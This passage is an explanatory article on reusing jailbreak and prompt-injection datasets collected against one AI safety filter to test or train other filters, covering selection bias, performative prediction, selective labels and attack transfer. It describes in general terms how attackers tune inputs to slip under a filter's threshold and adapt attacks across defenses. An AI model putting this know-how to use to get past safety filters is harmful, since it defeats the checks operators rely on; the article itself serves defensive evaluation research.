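# Attack datasets gathered against one filter: how well they test and train other filters

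## What is an attack dataset gathered against a single filter?

An attack dataset gathered against a single filter is a stored collection of malicious inputs, all written to get past the same defense. The inputs may be spam emails, malware files or, in most of the recent work, messages meant to make a large language model do something its operator forbids. For example, a company puts a chatbot online behind a filter, thousands of people try to beat the filter, and somebody saves what they typed. Months later, another team downloads the file to test or train its own filter, because good attacks take a lot of work to write and these are free. The saved attacks are the attack corpus, the filter they were written against is the source defender, and the second team's filter is the target defender. The attackers probed only the source defender, and the target defender may have quite different weaknesses.

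### How a filter decides

A filter is a component that scores an input or an output and then blocks it or lets it pass. Papers also call it a detector, a guard model or a guardrail. The score usually estimates the probability that the text is an attack. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how trustworthy these scores are, a downstream system compares the score with a threshold and then blocks, flags or trusts the text. "Defense" is a broader term that covers filters, protective instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the model's safety training.

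Filters differ in what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that the AI company Anthropic uses to keep its Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. A later one reads the answer together with the prompt. In a two-stage version, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, so an exchange flagged at the first stage is checked again rather than refused.

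Three metrics describe how well a defense works. Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks that achieve their goal against the defended system. Suppose a filter guarding an email assistant receives 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages, and flags 80 of the attacks and 100 of the harmless messages. Recall is 80 percent and the false-positive rate is 1 percent. Twenty attacks reach the assistant, but five of them fail because the model ignores them or carries them out incorrectly. The other 15 succeed, so the ASR is 15 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent of attacks that the filter missed.

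More than half of that week's 180 alarms were false, even at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, because harmless mail is so much more common than attacks. Operators therefore care a great deal about where the threshold is set. *PromptShield* (2025) gives the example of PromptGuard, a small and popular attack detector. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8 percent of attacks and 3 percent of harmless inputs. When the threshold was moved so that it flagged at most 1 percent of harmless inputs, recall fell to 12.8 percent. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at whichever threshold yields 1 percent false positives. This still slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because the threshold is chosen on the same harmless texts used for evaluation, while an operator has to choose it in advance. Cunningham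 and colleagues set their threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

ASR is the hardest of the three to define, because someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded and decide what counts as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the attackers' goals and resources, the criterion of success and how attempts are combined. One study may count every attempt, while another counts the best of many. If the 100 attacks in the example came from ten people who each got through at least once, the success rate per attacker would be 100 percent, even though the filter was the same.

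### Jailbreaks, injections, and what makes an attack adaptive

Most of these datasets contain jailbreaks, prompt injections or both. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user of a model tries to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions the model should follow. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Both kinds of injection are possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

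Jailbreaks and injections overlap. *SoK*, a survey of injection datasets (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), distinguishes jailbreaks by their goal and target (the model's safety training) and injections by their method. Making a translation tool write code is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.

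Refusal is also often the correct response to a jailbreak, but under an indirect injection the user's own request is still legitimate. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an assistant that drops that request has not solved the problem. So a corpus of jailbreaks may well contain prompts that an injection filter should not flag. Testing a filter on indirect injections is further complicated because, in deployment, it sees the planted instruction inside a host document. A test on the instruction alone does not measure how the filter handles that input, and *Confidently Wrong* accounts for this.

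A static test evaluates a defense on attacks that someone fixed before seeing it. An adaptive attack is designed or revised using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the now common practice of evaluating defenses on fixed sets of known prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they were released.

An attack is static or adaptive only in relation to a particular defense, so its wording alone does not show which it is. Someone who spends a week revising an email against filter A is an adaptive attacker of filter A. If a researcher later runs the same email unchanged against filter B, which is called a replay, the email is a static test of filter B. If it also gets past filter B, the attack transfers.

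### Where the attacks come from

The oldest source is the traffic of a working service. NIST mentions Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, as systems that learned continuously from newly received samples, and notes that attackers exploited this by submitting samples crafted to mislead the next version. Attackers in a production log faced whichever version was live that day. They saw only what an ordinary customer sees, such as whether a test message arrived or whether a chatbot answered. Public datasets of this kind tend to be small. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, draws 802 of its attacks from two datasets derived from real deployments and 8,423 from one other public dataset.

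In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in which 183 active participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind a prototype filter, answer all ten questions on a forbidden list. They could see the guarded model's replies and refusals. Bounties target different defenses, so a file labelled only "bounty submissions" could mix attacks on several of them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers filters already in service, with occasional side programs for filters the company hopes to launch. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a round against classifiers not yet deployed publicly, and in 2026 Anthropic began taking reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in its model Fable 5.

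Paid red teams are groups that a developer hires to attack its own system, often before release. They attack the version the developer gives them, which may never be released in that form, and they can get more detailed feedback than a customer would, even the filter's scores. Red-teaming and bounties can overlap. Cunningham and colleagues ran much of their red-teaming as a bounty, but also had experts outside it who used automated tools.

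Public games and competitions produce the largest collections. Prize money attracts many of the contestants. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies. The organizers choose the defender and the feedback contestants receive, and these choices vary. In Gandalf, the password-guessing game described in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), players meet a different defense at each level and read the model's reply or a refusal message. Contestants in the email challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) knew how the defenses operated but never saw the assistant's output. They saw only which of the attack's objectives each email had met.

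Finally, a program can search for attacks. It proposes a candidate, tries it on the target, scores the outcome and revises the candidate, repeating this thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target. With white-box access, the program has access to the target's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would help the attack most. With less access, it gets the target's output scores, and with the least, only the final answer. The source defender is the system the program attacks during the search. In the work of He and colleagues, this was a frozen language model, and the program kept every injection that succeeded against it.

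### All attempts, working attempts, evading attempts

People use "the attack dataset" for three different things. The first is everything the attackers tried. The second is the part that would have worked on the unprotected system. The third, the evading subset, is the part that got past the source defender.

Suppose the email assistant's operator reruns all 100 attacks with the filter switched off and finds that 60 of them work. The filter had caught 45 of those 60, and the other 15 are the successes already counted.

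| Attacks used | Number | Flagged by the filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Would have worked without the filter | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Evading subset | 15 | 0 | 0% |

It is the same filter and the same week in every row. The zero is pure bookkeeping, because membership in the last group requires that the filter missed the attack. (Five more attacks also slipped by the filter and then did nothing. Some collections would count them as evading, so it is worth checking whether the label refers to the filter's verdict or to the final outcome.)

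In real collections the groups differ far more in size. Abdelnabi and colleagues obtained 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of them made the assistant perform the forbidden action, whether or not a filter detected them, and about 3,000 did so undetected. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions. They included every competition entry, and for two of the contests they put the share that achieved its objective at about 2 percent. Anthropic's testers sent some 695,000 queries to one version of its filters and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. To count as high-risk, an attack had to draw answers to more than five of eight target questions, each scoring at least half as well on a grading rubric as an unguarded model's answer. Most of the other queries were presumably probes and failed attempts.

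Publishers differ in which attacks they release. The benchmark in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from another public competition, contains only successful attacks, with up to nine for each pairing of a model and a forbidden behavior and 2,679 in total. Only a subset of the attacks on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) is openly available, so anyone who reuses the public file gets attacks gathered against a narrower range of models than the competition included.

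The middle group is the hardest to recover, because a filter that blocks a message before the model reads it leaves no record of what the model would have done. Abdelnabi and colleagues solved this by letting the assistant process flagged emails too, and logging both the filter's decision and the assistant's response. That works only when the filter is separate from the model. A defense in the system prompt or the model's training can't be bypassed this way, and Pfister and colleagues note that it can be hard even to tell whether such a defense detected anything. The only way to learn what an unprotected system would have done is to run the attack again on one.

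### Two kinds of reuse

A second team can use the corpus to test a different filter. *CourtGuard* (2025), for example, evaluates a new injection filter on a random sample of 5,000 of the more than 460,000 submissions to the email challenge. The sample comes from the first of the three groups, and by the organizers' counts, most emails in that group never made the assistant do anything. Such a test measures the new filter's recall on attacks written against other defenses, but an operator wants to know how the filter will perform once attackers target it.

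Pfister and colleagues write the distribution of attacks as $P_{\mathcal{M},\mathcal{D}}$, with the application $\mathcal{M}$ and the defense $\mathcal{D}$ as subscripts, because attackers respond to both. A corpus is a sample from $P_{\mathcal{M},\mathrm{source}}$, but the operator wants to know about $P_{\mathcal{M},\mathrm{target}}$. The systematic difference between the two is the defender-specific bias. For testing, the main question is how large this bias is and whether it raises or lowers the measured recall or ASR.

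The other use is training. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) builds training data for a detector from submissions to HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which contestants tried to make a model output a set phrase. It replaces the keyword in each entry with a random string, presumably so that the classifier cannot rely on the keyword. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest training classifiers on the 29,000 prompts in their own dataset that triggered the action, and stress-testing new defenses with the 3,000 that also evaded detection.

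Even if attacks gathered against one filter would make a misleading test of another, they could still be decent training data for it. Training data only has to teach a filter something useful about the attacks it will meet, not mirror them. The training helps if the filter then catches more of the attacks aimed at it, at the same false-positive rate. But the filter may mainly learn to recognize what people wrote to get around the original one.

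## How does a filter shape the attacks recorded against it?

A filter changes the record of attacks on it in three ways. Attackers reword a message until it gets through, so what they end up sending depends on the filter. Curators, who turn the raw log into a dataset, often keep only the attacks that got through. And the operator can confirm whether a message was an attack in only some cases, because a blocked message has no effects to observe.

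These mechanisms need different remedies. A curator can undo the selection by publishing the failed attempts too, and an operator can recover missing labels by checking a sample of the blocked messages. But better record-keeping can't show what attackers would have tried against a different filter.

### Keeping only what got through

Selection distorts a corpus even when no attacker adapts to a filter. Suppose a research group has 1,000 attacks that people wrote before filters A and B existed. Filter A misses 100 of them, filter B misses 200, and 60 get past both. Across all 1,000 attacks, recall is 90 percent for A and 80 percent for B, so A is the better filter.

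Now suppose a curator wants a difficult benchmark and keeps only the 100 attacks that A missed, so A's recall on it is 0 percent. B misses 60 of the 100, which gives it a recall of 40 percent, and anyone who sees only the benchmark will conclude that B is better. If the curator had kept B's 200 misses instead, B would have scored 0 percent and A 70 percent.

| Attacks in the test | Number | A's recall | B's recall |
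|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Attacks that A missed | 100 | 0% | 40% |
| Attacks that B missed | 200 | 70% | 0% |
| Attacks that A or B missed | 240 | 58% | 17% |

In general, the share of the evading subset that also gets past the target defender is

$$\frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{source misses})}$$

and the target's recall on that subset is one minus this fraction. With A as the source, the fraction is 0.06/0.10, or 60 percent. The target's overall recall does not appear in the formula. What matters is how far the two filters' mistakes overlap, and overall recall leaves that almost completely open. Filters with 90 and 80 percent recall could share anywhere from none to 100 of their misses, so B's score on A's misses could be anything from 100 percent down to 0.

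If the two filters made their mistakes independently, they would share 20 misses (a tenth of B's 200), and B would catch 80 percent of A's misses, the same as its overall recall. The evading subset therefore gives an accurate estimate of a target's recall when the target's mistakes are unrelated to the source's. Such independence is probably rare. Developers train filters on similar public data and often start from similar language models, so an attack that fools one filter is more likely than the average attack to fool another. Where that holds, the evading subset understates the target's overall recall.

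Selecting only attacks that evade A also distorts comparisons between filters that weren't used in the collection. Suppose filters B and C each miss 200 of the 1,000 attacks, but C shares only 20 of those misses with A. On the attacks that evade A, C scores 80 percent and B scores 40, though they are equally good overall. The benchmark ranks them by how few misses they share with A. A filter fine-tuned from A would therefore score worse than an equally good filter built from an unrelated model.

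Pooling the misses of several filters helps a little. The last row of the table keeps every attack that at least one of the two filters missed. Both scores are far too low, but A correctly ranks higher because the pool contains every miss by either filter and both scores have the same denominator. This works only for the filters whose misses were pooled, since many of C's misses may lie outside the pool and so not count against C. Publishing all 1,000 attacks, with each filter's verdict on each, avoids the problem.

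### Attackers who respond to the filter

The example assumed that people wrote the attacks before the filters existed. In a live log, people wrote the attacks against the filter in service, so even a complete list of attempts is biased by that filter. The threat model behind the Gandalf game includes this effect by making the distribution of attacks depend on the defense. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general theory of predictions that change the data they are about. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

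Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that attacks on machine learning systems fit the same framework. Zhu and Han (2026) apply it to language model filters in *Performative Scenario Optimization*. When a filter blocks openly malicious requests, attackers reword them, and the reworded versions become the operator's next batch of training data.

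The central object is the distribution map, written $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a filter, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of inputs, with their true labels, that turns up once that filter is in service. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly filter $\theta$ does on an example $z$. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as a filter's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

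$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The decoupled performative risk separates the filter that brought about the data from the filter under evaluation:

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

For attack datasets, consider only attacks, and let the loss be 1 when the filter misses an attack and 0 when it flags one. Let $\theta$ be the source filter and $\theta'$ the target. Then $\mathrm{PR}(\theta')$ is the target's miss rate on attacks aimed at the target, and $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ is its miss rate on attacks aimed at the source. Replaying the full log measures $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$. Replaying only the attacks that evaded the source measures neither, because the curator has selected them by outcome.

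Replay is attractive because it needs no new attackers. As Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, data from a single deployment are enough to estimate the decoupled risk of every other model. One corpus yields a number for any filter that anyone cares to build. The difficulty is what the number leaves out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, split the performative risk into two terms. In the notation used here:

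$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta')=\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')+\big[\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')\big]$$

The equation is true by algebra. The term in brackets is the defender-specific bias, and a replay measures only the term before it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that existing data are not, in general, enough to determine how any other model would perform after deployment.

The direction of the bias can be worked out in one idealized case. Suppose attackers care only about getting through, however much effort it takes, and always find the best attack available. Attackers facing filter B could send the attacks that others wrote against filter A, so anything they send instead must work at least as well against B. Therefore $\mathrm{PR}(\theta')$ is at least as large as $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$, and replay can understate B's miss rate but not overstate it.

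The argument can fail when real attackers get tired. If B blocks nearly everything, many people may give up after two tries, and their half-hearted attempts could be easier to catch than the determined ones in A's log. B's measured miss rate would then be lower in service than on replay, though a more persistent attacker might still get through.

The basic theory also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that in the standard setup, the world reacts to each model as though it were the first ever deployed. But attackers remember what worked on the previous version, reuse it, and share it with others, so logs from a filter's first month and its second year may differ a good deal even if the filter never changed.

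### A bound on the error of replay

If similar filters provoke similar attacks, then replay between similar filters should not go far wrong. Perdomo and colleagues make the first half of that sentence precise. They call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two sets of parameters,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one heap into the other. The constant $\varepsilon$ describes how strongly attackers react to a change in the filter, and if it is zero, they ignore the filter.

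The second ingredient is a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the data, which means that moving an example by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $L\cdot d$. The bound then follows in one line:

$$\big|\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')-\mathrm{PR}(\theta')\big|=\Big|\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\ell(z;\theta')-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta')}\ell(z;\theta')\Big|\le L\,W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le L\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

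The equality follows from the definitions and compares the same filter, $\theta'$, on two sets of attacks. The first inequality is a standard result called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. Intuitively, moving each stored attack to its place in the other heap changes its loss by at most $L$ times the distance it moves, so the average loss changes by at most $L$ times the average distance. The last inequality is the definition of sensitivity.

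If $L$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the two filters are 0.2 apart, the margin is 0.1. A loss of 0.20 on replay then means a loss between 0.10 and 0.30 in service. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner use intervals of this kind to rule out bad models without deploying them. When they have logs from several deployed models, they use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

### Thresholds and determined attackers

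The bound is of little use for the filters people run. They either block a message or pass it, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold. An arbitrarily small edit can cause that jump, so no finite $L$ works.

Replaying recorded attacks can badly misjudge a filter that differs only slightly from the one they were recorded against. In a small example, filter A blocks every message with a suspicion score of 0.50 or more. All the attacks start at 0.60, and the attackers, who can see the score, edit each one down to 0.495. Filter B computes the same score but blocks from 0.49 upward, so it flags every attack in a replay of A's log, for a recall of 100 percent. Once B is in service, the attackers edit down to 0.485 instead, and B's recall is zero. The parameters of the two filters differ by 0.01 and so do the attacks, so the sensitivity condition holds with $\varepsilon=1$.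 Yet B's miss rate is zero on replay and 100 percent in service, which is the largest gap possible.

Replay gives the correct answer in the other direction, from the stricter filter to the laxer one. Attacks written against the stricter filter score 0.485, so they also pass the laxer one, and live attackers would get past it too. How misleading a corpus is therefore depends partly on whether the filter it was gathered against was stricter or laxer than the target, at least when both use much the same score.

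The bound would hold for a smoother measure than the verdict, such as the average suspicion score, which differs by only 0.01 between the two sets of attacks. But an operator can't tell from the average score how many attacks get through.

The attackers' behavior can break the other condition too. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies people who know a decision rule exactly and benefit only if it goes their way, so they either move exactly to the boundary or don't move at all. In one of the paper's examples, people start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, the threshold is at 1, and everybody has just enough incentive to reach it. If the threshold is 1.01 instead, about 14 percent of them no longer have enough incentive and stay where they started, near 0. If it is 1.0001, about 1.4 percent stay put. The second step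 is a hundred times smaller than the first, but its effect is only ten times smaller. As the step shrinks further, the ratio of effect to step grows without limit, so no value of $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

Perdomo and colleagues avoid such jumps in their credit-scoring simulation by assuming that applicants benefit from every reduction in their predicted risk, whether or not it gets them the loan. This assumption fits filter attackers poorly. An attacker's program that can read the filter's score will use a slightly lower score to help choose what to try next, but the attacker gains nothing until a message gets through.

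The bound also contains a distance between parameters, but two companies' filters usually have no parameters in common and may not even have the same number of them. Even within one architecture, the distance is a poor guide to how differently two filters behave, because shuffling a network's internal units changes the parameters a great deal without changing its behavior. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ until they have observed how attackers respond to more than one filter.

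But people are often much less precise than the theory assumes. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt collect evidence of this. Lenders in the United States commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their better loans, yet a 2003 dataset of scores has no visible jump at 620. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but with a lot of variation, and those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction.

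New York's high school exit exams are the exception. Scores bunched just above the pass mark because the teachers grading the exams nudged them over it, and the bunching disappeared after the state reformed grading. Bunching seems to require someone who knows the rule and controls the result. An automated search with access to a filter's scores is in the position of those teachers, while a contestant who sees only refusals is more like the Kenyan participants. This suggests that attacks written by people are less closely fitted to the filter they were gathered against than attacks found by a search program, so replaying them on another filter should be less misleading.

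### Labels the operator never sees

Operators also use their logs to retrain. They fit a new filter to last month's data, deploy it, collect another month of data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop settles on a stable model, one that is optimal for the data it produces, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data change only mildly with the model. With hard thresholds, the loop may never settle. In the one-dimensional model of Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, retraining alternates between two thresholds if any fraction of the population, however small, does not adapt.

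Both results assume that the operator can see the correct label of everything in the log, but often it cannot. For example, a bank has every applicant's file but finds out who would repay only among the people it lends to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve."

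Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a single round of retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the right model as the parameter space allows. Their proof (Proposition 3.1) is an example, restated here in terms of lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature $x=-1$ and one in ten has $x=1$. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and a maximum $B$, and predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bank lends whenever $\theta x\ge 0$.

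If the bank could see all the labels, its average loss would be

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

This rises with $\theta$ over the whole permitted range, so the best choice is $\theta=0$, at which the bank lends to everyone. If the bank instead starts with any positive $\theta$, it lends only to people with $x=1$, all of whom repay. On those cases the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ grows, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to $B$, the opposite end of the range from the best choice. With $B=5$, the model gives nine-tenths of the applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying, though all of them would have repaid. Nobody in the example changes their behavior in response to the model, so the missing labels cause the entire error.

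The proposition describes an extreme case, so it establishes how bad the outcome can get but gives little indication of how bad it usually is. Because the model has only one parameter, it has to treat evidence in favor of one group as evidence against the other. A model that could set the two groups' probabilities separately would still have no data on the rejected group, but it would have no reason to rate that group poorly.

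Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the full-information solution than their own method, which assumes nearly the worst about rejected applicants within plausible limits. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. This suggests that pooling the logs of successive versions of one filter would do little to fix the problem, since those versions probably blocked much the same things.

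### How a filter's log differs from a bank's

The same thing can happen with a filter. Suppose all the traffic is harmless, nine-tenths of it contains computer code, and the filter passes only plain conversation. If the operator retrains the filter on the messages it passed, its mistaken confidence that code is harmful will keep growing, because the training data contains no harmless code to correct it. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media content moderation among the areas with this problem.

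Spam filtering is the closest parallel. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers users who never check the mail that a filter has marked as spam, and warns that this can severely impair learning methods that adjust after each mistake. Users correct the filter when spam reaches the inbox but not when it blocks good mail, so every correction pushes it toward blocking more.

In other respects an operator is better off than a bank. A bank can never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but an operator can check a blocked message because it is still in the log. Someone can read it or run it on a copy of the assistant that has no access to anything real, much as the organizers of the LLMail-Inject email challenge did. Reviewers mislabel some messages, and a long conversation is harder to reconstruct because nobody knows what the attacker would have typed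 next if the filter had let the first message through. The operator can also compare messages from the same account. If one account sends forty variants of a message and the last one succeeds, the other thirty-nine were almost certainly attacks.

An operator can know less about the messages its filter passes than a lender knows about the loans it approves. A default is hard to overlook, but an attack that quietly copies a few files may never be noticed. The log then records the attack as an ordinary message, and a filter trained on that log learns that such messages are safe.

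Filters also differ from judges and loan officers in what their decisions depend on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from selectively labeled data under two assumptions. The first is that labels are missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded facts, having a label is unrelated to what the label is. The second is strict overlap, meaning that every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. Judges and loan officers can violate the first assumption by acting on things they never write down. A filter that decides from the logged text alone satisfies it, but a fixed threshold violates the second assumption because the filter always blocks everything above the threshold, leaving those cases no chance of getting a label.

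This is consistent with a warning in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) that standard corrections for selection bias often fail here even when there are no hidden factors. Some randomness helps. Valdrighi and colleagues use a small set of randomly accepted applicants to estimate a quantity that their method needs. For a bank, that means making some bad loans, but the operator of a filter can send a random share of blocked messages to a reviewer at much lower cost.

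### Too hard on the source, too easy on the target

An attack dataset gathered against one filter is an unfairly hard test of that filter. Even if the dataset includes failed attempts, all of the attacks come from people who were trying to beat that filter, while the other filters in a comparison face attacks meant for a different target. The source filter will therefore tend to rank near the bottom, and outscoring it on this dataset is only weak evidence that a new filter is better.

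The same corpus can be too easy for a target filter, because none of the contributors were looking for that filter's weak points. Keeping only the attacks that filter A missed makes the test harder. Filter B had 80 percent recall on all 1,000 attacks and 40 percent on the ones that A missed. Suppose B's recall is 55 percent after attackers have worked on it for a month. Then the full set overestimated B's recall, the subset underestimated it, and no one could have worked out the 55 percent from either.

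A stored attack that gets past B and still does its harm is more informative than B's overall score, because it shows a real gap in B no matter which filter the attacker was targeting. A flagged attack shows only that B stops that exact text, which someone attacking B would have kept editing.

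## Do attacks written against one AI defense work on another?

Many attacks written against one defense also work on another, often for reasons largely unrelated to the filter. An attack on a guarded chatbot has to get past the filter and also get the model behind it to comply. When someone replays the attack against a different filter in front of the same model, only the filter has changed, so the attack works on the model as well as it did before.

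Around 2013, researchers noticed that an image altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, even networks trained on different pictures. A well-known early case of such transfer in language models came from GCG, a program that uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a forbidden request. Strings it found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 percent on Claude 1 and GPT-4, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

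Those strings mostly look like gibberish, and attacks in ordinary prose seem to transfer better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares GCG with PAIR, a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. PAIR's jailbreaks for Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The suggested reason is that developers train models on similar data, so the models are vulnerable to prompts with similar meanings. PAIR's prompts also held up better against two defenses, one that blocks improbable-looking text and one that scrambles copies of the prompt.

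### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea of shared weaknesses on 20 open-weight models. They gave every model the same 10,329 prompts (33 jailbreak techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) and sampled ten answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak succeeds if its highest-scoring answer gets at least 0.5, and its strength is the average score of all ten answers.

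Researchers measured how alike two models are by taking 10,000 harmless prompts and finding, for each one, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly in its internal activations. The more these lists overlapped, the more alike they considered the models. An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and tended to predict it better when the two models were more alike. All of the very similar pairs shared weaknesses, and so did some dissimilar pairs.

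This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training. So Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, without showing it any of the other model's responses to harmful prompts. This made the two models' representations more alike, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original.

The experiment tested models rather than filters, but the result probably also holds for filters built on similar models, since many filters are language models or use the activations of one. The result also suggests that an attack that succeeds on every attempt is more likely to work against other targets than one that succeeds once in ten. A corpus that stores only a single yes or no per attack doesn't record this difference.

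### What contestants reuse and what they adapt

Attackers also rely on attacks transferring from one defense to another. In a capture-the-flag competition at the 2024 SaTML conference, teams first wrote defenses for a chatbot that held a six-character secret. A defense could combine protective instructions, a Python filter and a language-model filter. The organizers accepted 44 defenses that left the chatbot useful, and teams then tried to break as many as they could in as few chats as possible. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports 137,063 chats, in which teams broke every defense at least once.

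Those chats contain only 40,878 distinct opening messages, so the average opening appears in more than three chats. Some of these repeats are further tries against the same defense. But two of the three winning attack teams describe sending a common attack to many defenses and, only where it failed, adapting it to particular features of the defense. For example, all three winning defenses planted fake secrets in the chatbot's instructions, and attackers had to learn what these decoys were before they could get the real secret. An attack revised to get past one defense's decoys contains details that are useless against a defense with different decoys.

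Debenedetti and colleagues released each chat together with the defense it targeted, so every defense could be tested on the attacks made for the other 43. Such a test would be complicated. In about a third of the successful chats, the attacker sent more than one message and wrote the later ones in response to the chatbot's replies, which would have been different under another defense.

An earlier online game, Tensor Trust, comes closer to replaying attacks against other defenses. Each player wrote a prompt to guard an account and then tried to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to open other players' accounts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, collected 126,808 attacks and built a benchmark by pairing some of them at random with defenses from the game. They first dropped every attack that players had used against only one account, on the assumption that it would not transfer. They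 then kept the random pairs in which the attack worked on at least two of three reference models, and 775 pairs remained after a manual check. The benchmark is a good source of attacks that transfer, but it can't show how often attacks transfer, because the selection removed most of the ones that didn't.

In a small test outside the game, Toyer and colleagues took three attacks that had shown some promise and adapted them to ten wordings of a request that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally refused. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

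### Replaying the email attacks

The LLMail-Inject challenge provides a direct replay on separate filters. Its 208,095 distinct prompts came from 839 participants over two phases. In the first phase each submission went to one of 40 combinations of an assistant (Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini), an inbox arrangement and a defense. Abdelnabi and colleagues used five defenses, and contestants knew which one they faced:

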